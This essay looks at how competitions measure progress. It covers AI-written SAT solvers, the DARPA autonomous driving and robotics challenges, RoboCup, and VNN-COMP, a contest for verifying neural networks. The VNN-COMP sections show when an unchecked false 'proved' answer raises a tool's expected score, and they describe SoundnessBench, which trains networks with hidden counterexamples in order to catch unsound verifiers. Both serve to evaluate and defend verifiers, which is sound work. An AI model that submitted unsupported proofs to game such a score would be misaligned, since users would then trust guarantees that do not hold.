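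Under this arrangement, people who develop new techniques by hand can still win a prize, and later agents depend on those techniques. SATLUTION began with five published solvers, and Green and colleagues' agents drew on sixty years of research. Readers can still compare AI-made solvers with the rest because all of them run under the same rules and limits.

The labels will be hard to apply, though. The track descriptions don't say how much help from AI makes a solver "AI-tuned", and many programmers now use coding assistants for routine work. The organisers can't check who wrote a line of code the way they can check a proof, so they have to rely largely on what entrants tell them. The labels also describe how a team made its solver, not how widely the solver works. A hundred specialists written by hand would raise the same doubts about the score.

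## What robotics challenges gained from public demonstrations

Robotics competitions can rarely repeat tests as freely as the SAT Competition, which can run every solver on hundreds of formulas and start again if something goes wrong. Each robotics team usually gets one or two attempts on a course somebody else has built, and its robot's sensors, motors and software must all work at the same time.

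Organisers accept this because the usual way of reporting results in robotics is worse. *Robot Competitions* (Behnke, 2006) describes how teams choose their own tasks and solve them in the laboratory where they built the robot. Behnke, whose team at the University of Freiburg built football-playing robots, calls this "proof by video". A video can show that a robot worked once, but not how often it failed off camera or whether it would work in another building. In a public challenge, the team does not choose the place, the time or the task.

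The drawback of public demonstrations is that they test the whole robot at once. Behnke warns that when one robot beats another, it is often unclear whether its camera, program or motors made the difference.

### Three driving events

The US Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. To speed this up, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a desert course within ten hours, with nobody on board and no remote control. Teams had to find their own funding. In the race on March 13, 2004, the best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered only 7.4 of the 142 miles. DARPA announced a second race the next day and later doubled the prize (DARPA, 2014).

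In its report to Congress on the second race, DARPA (2006) says it received 195 applications, up from 106. Staff watched 136 videos, visited 118 teams and tested 43 vehicles on a short course at a speedway, then picked 23 for the final. They made the race a blind test by closing the area to teams more than two months ahead and revealing the route only two hours before each start.

On October 8, 2005, Stanford University's car Stanley completed the 132-mile DARPA Grand Challenge course in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Three other vehicles finished within the ten-hour limit. A fifth, the truck TerraMax, stopped at sunset and finished the next day, over the limit. More than half of the finalists covered 26 miles or less, but nearly all the finalists got further than the best vehicle of 2004.

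The Urban Challenge of November 3, 2007, took place on the streets of a disused air base in California. According to DARPA, 89 teams applied and 11 reached the final, where they shared the roads with 30 cars driven by professionals. Teams got a map two days ahead but learned which checkpoints to visit only five minutes before they started. Officials scored each vehicle on its speed and on how well it obeyed California's driving rules. Boss, from a team led by Carnegie Mellon, beat Stanford's new car by 19 minutes.

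| Event | Course | Finalists | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, of which 4 within ten hours |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | 52 miles of streets with traffic | 11 | 6, of which 3 with some human help |

*Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009) describes how Urmson, Baker and colleagues built Boss, a self-driving vehicle. Its error recovery system had to step in 17 times during the final, mostly in ways a spectator would not have noticed. Twice, though, software bugs led Boss to treat an empty lane as blocked, so it turned round and drove two unnecessary miles. A test of the perception software alone would have recorded these errors, but the live course also showed that Boss could make them and still reach its destination. Urmson and colleagues acknowledge that the course had no pedestrians,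 traffic lights or bumper-to-bumper traffic.

### Where the people and methods went

Google co-founder Larry Page flew in to watch the 2007 final of the DARPA Urban Challenge, and two years later he asked Sebastian Thrun, a leader of the Stanford team, to build a self-driving car. New Equipment Digest (2017) reports that Thrun's first five hires had all taken part in the Urban Challenge. One of them was Chris Urmson, who had led the Boss team and later headed the driverless car firm Aurora. Bryan Salesky, who led Boss's software work, co-founded Argo AI, in which Ford committed to invest up to $1 billion. Jesse Levinson of the Stanford team co-founded Zoox. Google's project became Waymo, which in 2017 employed at least eight people from the DARPA events.

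Some of these people had done badly in the races. Anthony Levandowski, another of Thrun's five, entered a self-driving motorcycle in 2004. Brad Templeton writes in Robohub's *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures* (2017) that Levandowski forgot to switch on its stabiliser, so it fell over two seconds after release. According to IEEE Spectrum, the motorcycle still made Levandowski's reputation, and he went on to build Google's first self-driving car.

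An important piece of hardware also came from a losing team. In 2005 Team DAD's vehicle stopped after 26 miles and came twelfth. It carried a new kind of rotating lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, which used 64 units to scan in every direction. The brothers who ran the team also owned Velodyne, and a Velodyne lidar with 64 lasers was Boss's main sensor two years later. Stanley's software contributed a useful method for planning beyond the range of the car's lasers. It used the lasers to identify drivable ground close to the car, then searched the camera image for similar-looking ground further ahead.

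It is much harder to show that the challenges caused the driverless car industry. Thrun called the 2005 race "the birth moment of the modern self-driving car", according to R&D World, but his team won it. DARPA wrote in 2014 that the effects were not easy to quantify. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, by Campbell, How and Murray, draws mainly on their experience in the 2007 event but describes thirty years of rapid progress, so much of the work predates the races.

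Google's money is another possible cause. Larry Burns, General Motors' head of research during the challenges, said carmakers had expected the technology between 2030 and 2040, and that Google's founders brought the industry forward by at least a decade. Burns was a consultant for Waymo by then and had a reason to flatter it, but the carmakers' slow timetable makes his claim plausible. Page also knew Thrun already, and might have hired some of the same people without a race.

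The races probably helped Google decide to invest. A public final showed Page that the cars could drive in traffic and who could build them. Anthony Tether, DARPA's director at the time, said that after this demonstration "the Google people came in with the money". The dates fit his account, but he had run the programme and so was not a neutral source.

### The Robotics Challenge

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, DARPA tried the same approach with robots for places too dangerous for people. The DARPA Robotics Challenge started in October 2012 and ended with the Finals on June 5 and 6, 2015. This time the agency paid for much of the work. It also gave several teams an Atlas humanoid robot, made by Boston Dynamics, so that groups good at software could take part without building a robot. *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) 10 Years of Lessons Learned Put into Action* (Pippine, Strauss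 and colleagues, 2017) reports prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $500,000.

Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues (2017), in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, list the eight tasks. Each robot had to:

1. drive a utility vehicle
2. get out of it
3. open a door and go through
4. turn a valve
5. cut a hole in a wall
6. do a surprise task, which was to pull a switch on the first day and to move a plug on the second
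7. cross rubble
8. climb stairs

Each team had one run a day, with one hour to complete all eight tasks, and its better run decided its rank. Human operators controlled the robots remotely. The organisers degraded the connection between operators and robots, partly to imitate a disaster and partly to make teams build robots that could do more by themselves.

Three of the 23 finalists completed every task. According to The Robot Report, DRC-Hubo, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds; RunningMan, from the Florida institute IHMC, took 50:26; and Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP took 55:15.

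### Why the robots failed

In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams to explain their failures and compared the answers with videos of the event to settle a dispute. Their own team, WPI-CMU, had worked slowly and its robot had never fallen, while CHIMP's operators had hurried and their robot had fallen, which its designers had thought nearly impossible.

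Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast. The hurry affected the operators, and each of the top six teams made a serious operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem, and left believing that better controls for the operators would be the cheapest way to improve results. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) also linked performance to how teams divided the work between operator and robot.

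The software usually planned the robot's steps and kept its balance, while a person pointed out objects in the camera images. No robot could follow an instruction such as "turn valve 204" without help. One slow data link stayed on throughout the run, and Atkeson and colleagues think that teams relied too much on it and on their operators. So the poor connection led to less autonomy than it might have. Most teams also knew what kind of door handle, valve and vehicle to expect, so they gave the robot only one plan for each task. This saved work, but it made their results weak evidence of how the robots would perform in a different building.

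Even small differences from practice caused trouble. KAIST had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had trained with. A Japanese robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell. Three teams, including WPI-CMU, had missed software bugs despite extensive tests on copies of the course. Atkeson and colleagues doubt that formal verification would have helped much, because a proof about a robot's software needs assumptions about the physical world that tend to leave out things like dust, worn joints and leaking oil.

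The robots also lacked basic senses. Atlas could not measure sideways forces on its feet, which made it harder to avoid slipping. Atkeson and colleagues want robots to have sensitive skin and more cameras than a person has eyes. Their own Atlas had extra cameras on its wrists and knees. It also ran a program that estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings and froze the robot when it was about to push itself over. The pause gave the operator time to step in, which prevented several falls during practice and at the event.

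That program addressed a problem that laboratories had neglected. Researchers had put a lot of work into "push recovery", which is how a robot keeps its balance when something shoves it, but at the Finals the robots mostly knocked themselves over. None of them held the stair railing or leaned on a wall, because extra points of contact make planning more complicated.

Atkeson and colleagues conclude that designers should expect parts to fail and robots to fall. Both forearms of their Atlas robot rarely worked at the same time, so planning to drill with both hands was a big mistake. The evidence is limited because teams chose what to report and may not have known why a robot fell. But a team has little reason to invent its own mistakes, so the finding about operator errors is probably sound.

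### Was it a bust?

About a month after the Finals, Erik Sofge argued in Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* that the competition had failed. Many robots fell, and most lay there until people lifted them with cables, and their teams lost ten minutes. Only CHIMP got up by itself. The winner needed almost 45 minutes for tasks that Sofge thought a kindergarten child could do in ten.

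Sofge's more serious point was that DARPA had kept making the test easier. Under the original plan, robots would have climbed into the vehicle, gone up a ladder and broken through a concrete wall. In the Finals, teams placed the robot in the vehicle beforehand, four stairs replaced the ladder, and the robot only had to cut a small hole in the wall with a power tool. The plug in the surprise task had no prongs, and magnets held it in place. By Sofge's count, only the door was as hard as DARPA had announced. Pippine and colleagues, who helped to run the event, acknowledge that organisers are tempted to adjust the difficulty so that more teams can finish, and that doing so can affect the technical results.

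The case for the challenge rests partly on progress since the Trials, an earlier round in December 2013. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) compares the two events. In the Trials, robots had half an hour for each task, drew power through a cable and had a constant connection to their operators. Only three of the 16 teams scored more than half of the points. Eighteen months later, the robots ran on batteries and had an hour for all the tasks, yet ten of the 23 teams scored more than half. This suggests that the robots improved, but the tasks had also changed, so we can't tell by how much.

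Gill Pratt, who ran the programme, expected it to bring forward advances that had been 10 to 15 years away. Atkeson and colleagues more modestly called it a "useful reality test" and said that none of the robots could have coped with a real site like Fukushima. Of the teams that tried every task, only CHIMP and WPI-CMU got through both days without people having to rescue the robot. Atkeson and colleagues still expected dramatic improvements if DARPA held more such challenges. Sofge largely agreed, comparing the Finals to the failed race of 2004 and asking for another contest in which every robot has to fall and get up.

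Sofge is right that the Finals did not show robots ready for disasters, and the easier tasks made the score a poorer measure of that goal. But the event worked well as a test because it revealed weaknesses that years of laboratory videos had hidden. The original tasks might have revealed fewer, because if every robot had failed at the start, no one would have seen what went wrong later in the course.

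### How little one run can show

Suppose a robot succeeds at each task with probability p, and that success at one task doesn't affect the others. It then completes all eight with probability

p⁸

A robot that succeeds at each task with probability p = 0.8 has a 17% chance of completing the course without a failure. At p = 0.9 the chance is 43%, so the robot would still fail at least one task in most runs.

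A second run helps, but not enough to rank robots reliably. With two attempts, the weaker robot has a 31% chance of at least one perfect run, and the stronger one has a 68% chance. About one time in ten, spectators would see the weaker robot complete the course at least once and the stronger robot fail on both days.

In practice the tasks do affect each other. RunningMan damaged its hip in falls on the first day and was still limping at the end of the second. A lost connection or a nervous operator can also spoil several tasks in a row. If robots with the same average success rate tend to have good days and bad days, both perfect runs and disastrous ones become more common, and a single run is even weaker evidence of the robot's ability.

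The 2015 rankings changed a lot overnight. CHIMP led after the first day and finished third. KAIST was sixth after the first day, according to Computerworld, and won on the second. WPI-CMU scored 14 of 16 possible points over the two days, and ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* notes that no other team attempted every task without a fall or human help. The team won nothing because only each team's better run counted. In a real disaster, rescuers might well prefer its robot to one that does brilliantly one day and falls over the next. But the results were not all luck, since the teams in second, third and fifth place were the same as in the Trials.

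The driving events had the same weakness. In 2005 Carnegie Mellon's H1ghlander started first and drove ahead of Stanley until about the 100-mile mark. It had been losing engine power and finished third, about 20 minutes behind Stanley. Years later the team discovered a faulty part in the fuel system that may have decided who won the $2 million prize. The part was possibly damaged when the vehicle rolled over before the race.

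More runs would have been expensive. The 2005 event needed more than 200 staff in its last two weeks and cost DARPA about $7.8 million on top of the prize, for one race. CASP can test each method on dozens of proteins and repeat the blind test every two years for much less. The qualifying round gave DARPA cheaper evidence, since each vehicle could make at least three runs on a 2.5-mile course. The teams that did well there also did well in the desert, so the race result was not just luck.

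### RoboCup, a league instead of a prize

Teams have competed regularly in RoboCup, an international robot football competition, since 1997. By 2006 it had grown to 440 teams from 36 countries. Its founders want a team of humanoid robots to beat the human world champions by 2050. Behnke, who took part in RoboCup and drew up rules for its humanoid league, compares it with the DARPA races.

Football involves a lot of luck too, but a league plays many games and is held again the next year. Team Osaka was the best humanoid team three times in a row, which Behnke takes as evidence that the results measure something real. The test also gets harder with little effort from the organisers, because the opponents improve. The organisers bring the rules closer to those of human football as the robots get better.

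RoboCup has several leagues, which partly helps explain why a robot won. In one, every team used the same Sony robot dog, so a better result had to come from better software. Another is entirely simulated, so teams could work on tactics before anyone had robots able to carry them out. Teams with real robots later adopted some of these tactics. Behnke also recommends testing components separately, and wants winners to publish technical descriptions so that the whole field can learn from them.

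Goals in a robot football league show which team is better but not how good either team is, and the football is useful only to the extent that its skills carry over to other work. Anderson, Baltes and Cheng caution in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* that such contests may bias research. A prize for crossing a desert is easier to defend because the army wanted vehicles that could cross deserts. It also gives outsiders like Page a clear result to react to.

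DARPA's driving events combined the advantages of repetition and a definite finish line. DARPA held three in less than four years, and 35 of the teams that applied in 2005 had applied the year before. Teams in the Robotics Challenge had only the Trials and the Finals. Atkeson and colleagues point out that driverless cars reached real roads after three challenges, while disaster robots had had only one.

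### Driverless cars and humanoids in 2026

Waymo now carries paying passengers in cars with no one at the wheel. R&D World's retrospective on the 2005 race counted five US cities with driverless Waymo fleets. Those cities' streets have the pedestrians, traffic lights and heavy traffic that the 2007 course lacked.

The challenges can explain who started this industry and perhaps why Google invested when it did. They explain much less about how the cars became safe enough for passengers. If all 11 finalists in the Urban Challenge had finished, they would have driven 572 miles between them, far too few to measure how often a car injures someone. At 100,000 rides a week, a fault that affects one ride in 10,000 will occur about ten times a week. Companies had to find and fix such faults over many years of driving, helped by cheaper sensors and much better machine learning. Urmson said in 2017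 that it is comparatively easy to build a car that mostly works and hard to make it work all the time.

Humanoids have also improved greatly, but the link between DARPA's Robotics Challenge and today's humanoids is much weaker than the one between the Urban Challenge and Waymo. Robohub reported in August that robots had played the first football match with eleven humanoids on each side at RoboCup 2026. The first two-a-side games took place in 2005. The RoboCup league is much older than the Robotics Challenge, so the match is little evidence of what DARPA's contest achieved. Rainbow, a company whose researchers helped KAIST win in 2015, was not a product of the contest either, because KAIST's laboratory had spun it off before the Finals. The challenge may have helped such groups with money, publicity and experience.

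## What neural network verification competitions reward

The organisers of VNN-COMP, the main competition for programs that try to prove neural networks safe, award points for many answers they can't check. If a program wrongly reports that it has proved a network safe, the mistake is much harder to spot than a robot's fall at the DARPA finals, because other programs may be unable to settle the question.

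### What a verifier has to prove

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photo, and computes another list, such as a score for each possible label. A verification problem consists of a network, a region C of allowed inputs and a property that the output should have. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, express the property as a function h that is positive whenever the output is acceptable. The verifier then has to prove that

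h(x) > 0 for every x in C

The most common problem is local robustness. C contains every image in which each pixel differs from a given photo by at most ε, and h is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. If h is positive throughout C, no change of that size can make the network misclassify the photo. A verifier can return "proved", return "violated" with a counterexample, stop without a result, or run out of time.

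Nobody can test every image in C, so verifiers use bound propagation. They work through the network layer by layer and compute a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)

Neurons of this type, called ReLUs, pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The output is a + b, and we want to prove that it always stays below 1.5, so we define h(x) = 1.5 − a − b.

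Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so their sum can't exceed 2. That gives h ≥ −0.5, which neither proves nor disproves the property. The bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to reach 1 for the same input, although a reaches 1 only at x = 1 and b only at x = −1.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the region and bounding each piece separately. For x between 0 and 1, b is zero and a is at most 1, so h is at least 0.5. The same bound holds for x between −1 and 0, with a and b swapped. The two pieces cover the whole region, which proves the property. If the bounds for a piece are still too loose, the verifier splits it again.

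Verifiers need fewer splits when their bounds are tighter. The leading verifiers bound each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Here a never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and b never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1 for every x, which proves the property without any split. In large networks the lines are often too loose as well, so verifiers also have to split. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, as each variable does in a satisfiability problem.

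### How VNN-COMP awards points

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round, in which 11 teams entered 13 tools. Entrants and outsiders propose benchmarks, and the entrants vote on them. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the entrants vote for it, and into an extended track if it gets at least one vote. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and the extended track had six with 245. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers that cost the same. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that entrants in the 2025 round had to choose their settings before the final problems became public.

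A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and gets zero if it gives no answer. Speed doesn't count as long as the tool finishes within the time limit. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, treat negative totals as zero, and add up the results.

Competition organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "proved" answer comes with no evidence, and the organizers usually don't know the right answer themselves. A "proved" answer therefore counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

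### When a false proof pays

Suppose a verifier reports "proved" although the property is false, and another tool exposes the error with probability d. On average the false proof earns

10(1 − d) − 150d = 10 − 160d

Giving no answer scores zero, so a false proof has a higher expected score whenever d is below 10/160, or 6.25%. This doesn't imply that any team has cheated, and researchers who enter under their own names would risk their reputations by doing so. The more realistic danger is an unintentional bug that developers have little scoring incentive to look for.

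The scoring rule is fairly lenient even when other tools expose every error. If a share q of a verifier's "proved" answers are false, each such answer earns 10 − 160q points on average. A verifier that is wrong in one proof out of 20 would average 2 points per proof, though an engineer who needs a guarantee for an aircraft could hardly use it.

A larger penalty would make false proofs lose points on average only if it exceeded 10(1 − d)/d, where d is the chance that another tool finds a counterexample. If d is 1%, the penalty has to exceed 990 points. If no other tool can find a counterexample, d is zero and no penalty is large enough. The SAT Competition can disqualify a solver for one wrong answer because the proofs it requires expose nearly all such errors.

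How much an error lowers a tool's score also depends on the benchmark. The cersyve benchmark has only 12 problems, so a tool with 11 correct answers and one error has a negative total and receives zero. On safeNLP, which has 1,080 problems, an error lowers a strong tool's score by only about 1.5 of the 100 rescaled points. Once a tool's total is negative, further errors don't lower its score. Two tools finished safeNLP in 2026 with −3,270 and −97,530 points, and both received zero. Scoring choices like these can change close rankings. When Kaulen and colleagues tried a different scoring scheme for 2025, the tools in fifth and sixth place swapped positions.

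### The vision transformer case

For one benchmark in the 2023 competition, d was probably close to zero. The benchmark came from the team behind α,β-CROWN ("alpha-beta-CROWN"), the verifier that wins VNN-COMP most often, and it tested vision transformers, which apply the transformer design from language models to images. To avoid trivial or hopeless problems, the team removed every image that simple bound propagation could already handle and every image for which an attack found a counterexample. An attack starts at a random point in the region and moves step by step towards inputs that lower h. The team allowed 1,000 restarts with 100 steps each, and kept 100 images for each of two networks.

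This made the benchmark challenging, but it also removed most of the problems that could have exposed a false proof. Zhou and colleagues recount that Marabou, another team's verifier, then reported a proof for every problem, and no entrant found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an external solver. The benchmark's description now includes a warning that the benchmark may not reveal soundness problems.

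The organisers still used the benchmark in 2026. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. On CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, ACT had managed only 35 proofs, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may be better suited to transformers. There is no evidence that its proofs are wrong, but the competition gives outsiders no way to check them. ACT's result also lowered every other tool's score on the benchmark. α,β-CROWN, for example, received 61.5 points instead of 100. The overall order of the tools would have been the same without ACT's result.

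### Planting counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to make false proofs detectable. They planted counterexamples in networks and hid them so that verifiers would not find them by an ordinary search.

They began with random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers and randomly gave each input one of two labels. For each network they used 20 inputs and chose ten to be flawed. For each flawed input, they picked a secret point near the edge of the allowed region where they wanted the network to give the wrong label. They then trained the network with two aims.

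The first aim of training was to make the network mislabel the secret points by a small margin. Attacks find an error more easily when the network prefers the wrong label by a wide margin, so training stopped increasing the margin once it reached 0.01. The second aim was to make the network label everything else correctly. An attack repeatedly searched around all 20 inputs, and the network learned to give the correct label at the points the attack found.

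These aims conflicted, because fixing the network at one point often broke it at another. The researchers therefore also trained it on points from up to 300 earlier rounds of attacks. When they left these points out in a test on four networks, they got no hidden counterexamples.

Finally, the researchers ran much stronger attacks on the finished networks and discarded every planted counterexample that the attacks found. That left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, spread over 26 networks. In two networks that the researchers examined more closely, the counterexamples typically lay less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network labelled correctly. The benchmark also contains the 260 inputs without planted flaws, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

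Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers and found false proofs from three of them, including α,β-CROWN, which some of the researchers had helped to develop. α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, failed on two networks with "average pooling" layers, which shrink an image by averaging small patches of it. Both verifiers used the same software library, which computed bounds as if the patches always lay exactly side by side. In these networks they didn't, so the library returned wrong bounds, without any warning. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug.

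The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of the 30 planted counterexamples in three networks. Two of the networks were vision transformers, the same type as in the disputed benchmark. Marabou's developers suspected that its connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, caused the errors, but the exact cause remains unknown. The researchers found no false proofs from Marabou's 2024 version or from another verifier, PyRAT, though neither could handle the transformers.

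The bug in the shared library is the most worrying of these results for VNN-COMP, which relies on checking tools against each other. Two of the strongest tools had the same error, so comparing their results could have missed a false proof.

SoundnessBench can miss smaller bugs, however. The researchers deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT skip some of the subproblems created by branch and bound. On four networks, false proofs appeared only once a verifier skipped between 38% and 45% of the new subproblems. The benchmark's problems are hard enough that a slightly broken verifier often still can't reach a "proved" answer, so its bug goes undetected.

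VNN-COMP 2026 included a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 problems. The best tools found most of the planted counterexamples (α,β-CROWN found 45), so the benchmark now partly measures how well a tool searches for them. Zhou and colleagues had expected attacks to improve and recommended training new networks against stronger attacks. The benchmark still revealed nine errors, eight by NeuralSAT and one by α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark. Without that error, α,β-CROWN would have placed first on the benchmark.

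A simpler way to get problems with known answers is to build them from Boolean formulas. For the benchmark SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and translated each into a small network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In 2026 the organisers did not yet use such known answers for scoring, but they plan to look into it.

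### Which counterexamples count

Computers round numbers, so a verifier and the program that runs the network can compute slightly different outputs. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that broke a problem's constraints by a small amount. But one verifier could then correctly prove the original property while another found a counterexample valid only under the looser constraints, and the organisers could have had to accept both answers.

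Ladner and colleagues tightened the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output clearly breaks the property, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "proved" loses 150 points. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the counterexample still earns 10 points but no longer counts against other tools.

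The new rule protects a sound verifier from a penalty based on a rounding error. But two tools can still earn full points for contradictory answers in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that no fixed program can settle every such case.

### The 2026 results

The table shows five of the 13 tools in the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400.

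| Tool | Place | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN had won four years in a row, according to Illinois ECE's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, and it won again in 2025 and 2026.

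The penalty for incorrect answers did affect places further down the rankings. NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect answers reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks, and it would have finished third instead of fourth if it had left those cases unanswered. The official count doesn't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples. But 955 of the 1,135 incorrect answers in the regular track came from a single new tool, Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples, so tools probably lost points for faulty output more often than for false proofs.

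Vibecheck, which placed second, was written largely by AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It combines several known techniques, including straight-line bounds, with a branch-and-bound method that its developers describe as "maybe new". Its score was 97% of that of the winner, α,β-CROWN, although the α,β-CROWN team had been working on its verifier since 2020.

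Unlike the satisfiability solvers that agents have written, Vibecheck doesn't produce proofs that a separate program can check, so users have to judge it by its record. That record is good so far, with no incorrect answers and all 100 SAT ReLU problems solved, where the right answers are known. Vibecheck also never reported more proofs than α,β-CROWN on a regular-track benchmark, so its totals don't look suspiciously high. But the two tools use similar methods and might make the same mistakes. Bak also helps to organise VNN-COMP, though automatic scoring and public results limit any advantage from this.

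Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, another of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline to show how far simple methods go. It runs an attack, then tries bound propagation, and stops if neither works. It never splits a region, yet it solved 46% of the problems. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the sophisticated verifiers' advantage is mostly in proofs, which are the hardest answers to check.

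The baseline also shows which benchmarks have become too easy. SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 problems in a malware detection benchmark. Other benchmarks no longer separate the more advanced tools. Nine tools got full marks on LinearizeNN, a set of 60 problems about an aircraft taxiing system. LinearizeNN still counts as much towards the final score as the vision transformers do.

### What the competition has improved

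Common file formats are the clearest gain. *5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists standard interfaces among the competition's aims, along with fair comparison and bringing researchers together. Entrants use one format for networks and another, VNN-LIB, for properties. The first version of VNN-LIB had no precisely defined syntax, so tools sometimes read the same file differently. Version 2.0, new in 2026, fixes this and can also express properties that involve several networks. All the regular track's benchmarks are available in version 2.0.

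Verifiers have also become much faster. One of the oldest benchmarks, ACAS Xu, has 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its 186 problems originally took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of this improvement must come from faster computers, especially graphics processors. The problems have also been public for years, so developers could tune their tools to them. The SAT Museum ran old and new solvers on the same machines, but nobody has done this for verifiers. The organisers are considering benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

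It is hard to say how much of this the competition caused. Developers would probably still have built verifiers without it, but developing Vibecheck in two months would have been much harder without published methods, common formats and hundreds of ready-made test problems. The competition also gave Zhou and colleagues a reason to look for false proofs, because the Marabou case had shown that competition results could be wrong.

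### What the score leaves out

Most of the networks are small. The largest has 138 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, but it appears in only 18 problems. The vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. People who propose benchmarks often simplify a network so that the tools can handle it. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and the team that proposed them replaced one of their standard components. In a benchmark based on YOLO, a program for finding objects in images, a much smaller network replaces most of the original.

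Simplifying the benchmarks is reasonable, because a benchmark that no tool can solve can't be used to rank them. The entrants' vote also encourages simplification, since entrants have little reason to choose problems their own tools can't handle. A high score therefore shows that a tool works on the kind of network that current tools can verify.

Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less useful. Kaulen contributed six image networks trained so that verifiers could prove their robustness. One labels 57.7% of ordinary test images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove it robust on only 34.6% of the images when each pixel can change by up to about 3% of the brightness range.

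Many of the properties tested in these competitions are local, so a proof about one photo doesn't apply to the next. Whether resistance to small image changes is a good proxy for safety is a separate question. A few benchmarks are broader, such as Cersyve, which covers every state of a simple control system, but these systems have only two to six dimensions.

The leading tools have also converged on one approach. Ladner and colleagues report that the best performers again combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. This may be the best method available, but it weakens cross-checking because tools that work alike are more likely to fail on the same problems. PyRAT finished third but uses a different kind of bound, so it is more valuable as a check than its rank suggests.

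Some teams adjust their tools to each benchmark. The developers of NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, say they do this, while NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings for every benchmark. A user with a new network has no tailored settings, so a ranking that allows tuning may overstate how well a tool will work for them. The organisers have listed reducing this tuning among their ideas for future rounds.

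Entrants might also gain an advantage by proposing benchmarks that suit their tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular-track benchmarks. The 2026 scores show no sign that this decided the result. Vibecheck slightly outscored α,β-CROWN on those seven, by 646.1 points to 643.9, and α,β-CROWN got full marks on each of the other 17. A subtler advantage is still possible, because years of work on these benchmarks have probably shaped the methods that every team now copies.

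### Witnesses in software verification

Organisers of SV-COMP, a competition for programs that verify ordinary software, faced the same problem of unsupported "proved" answers. They give each test problem an expected answer and also ask verifiers for a witness, which is evidence that a separate program can check. If a verifier reports a fault, the witness describes how to reach it. If it reports that the software is correct, the witness contains facts that hold whenever the software reaches a certain point. For a loop that counts to ten, one might be that the counter never exceeds ten. The checking program then only has to confirm that the fact holds at the start and that no step of the loop can break it.

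*From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) compares the evidence that different techniques produce. Some analysis programs produce correctness witnesses, and formal verification produces machine-checkable proofs. AI agents produce counterexamples and explanations, but they also make things up. That tendency is a good reason to ask for witnesses when an agent has written the verifier.

A witness for a neural network could list the pieces into which the verifier split the region, with the bounds for each piece. In the example with two neurons, it would have two entries, one for negative x and one for positive x. A checker would confirm that the pieces cover the whole region and then recompute the bounds, without searching for a good way to split the region. On a hard problem, the list could become enormous, as early satisfiability proofs did.

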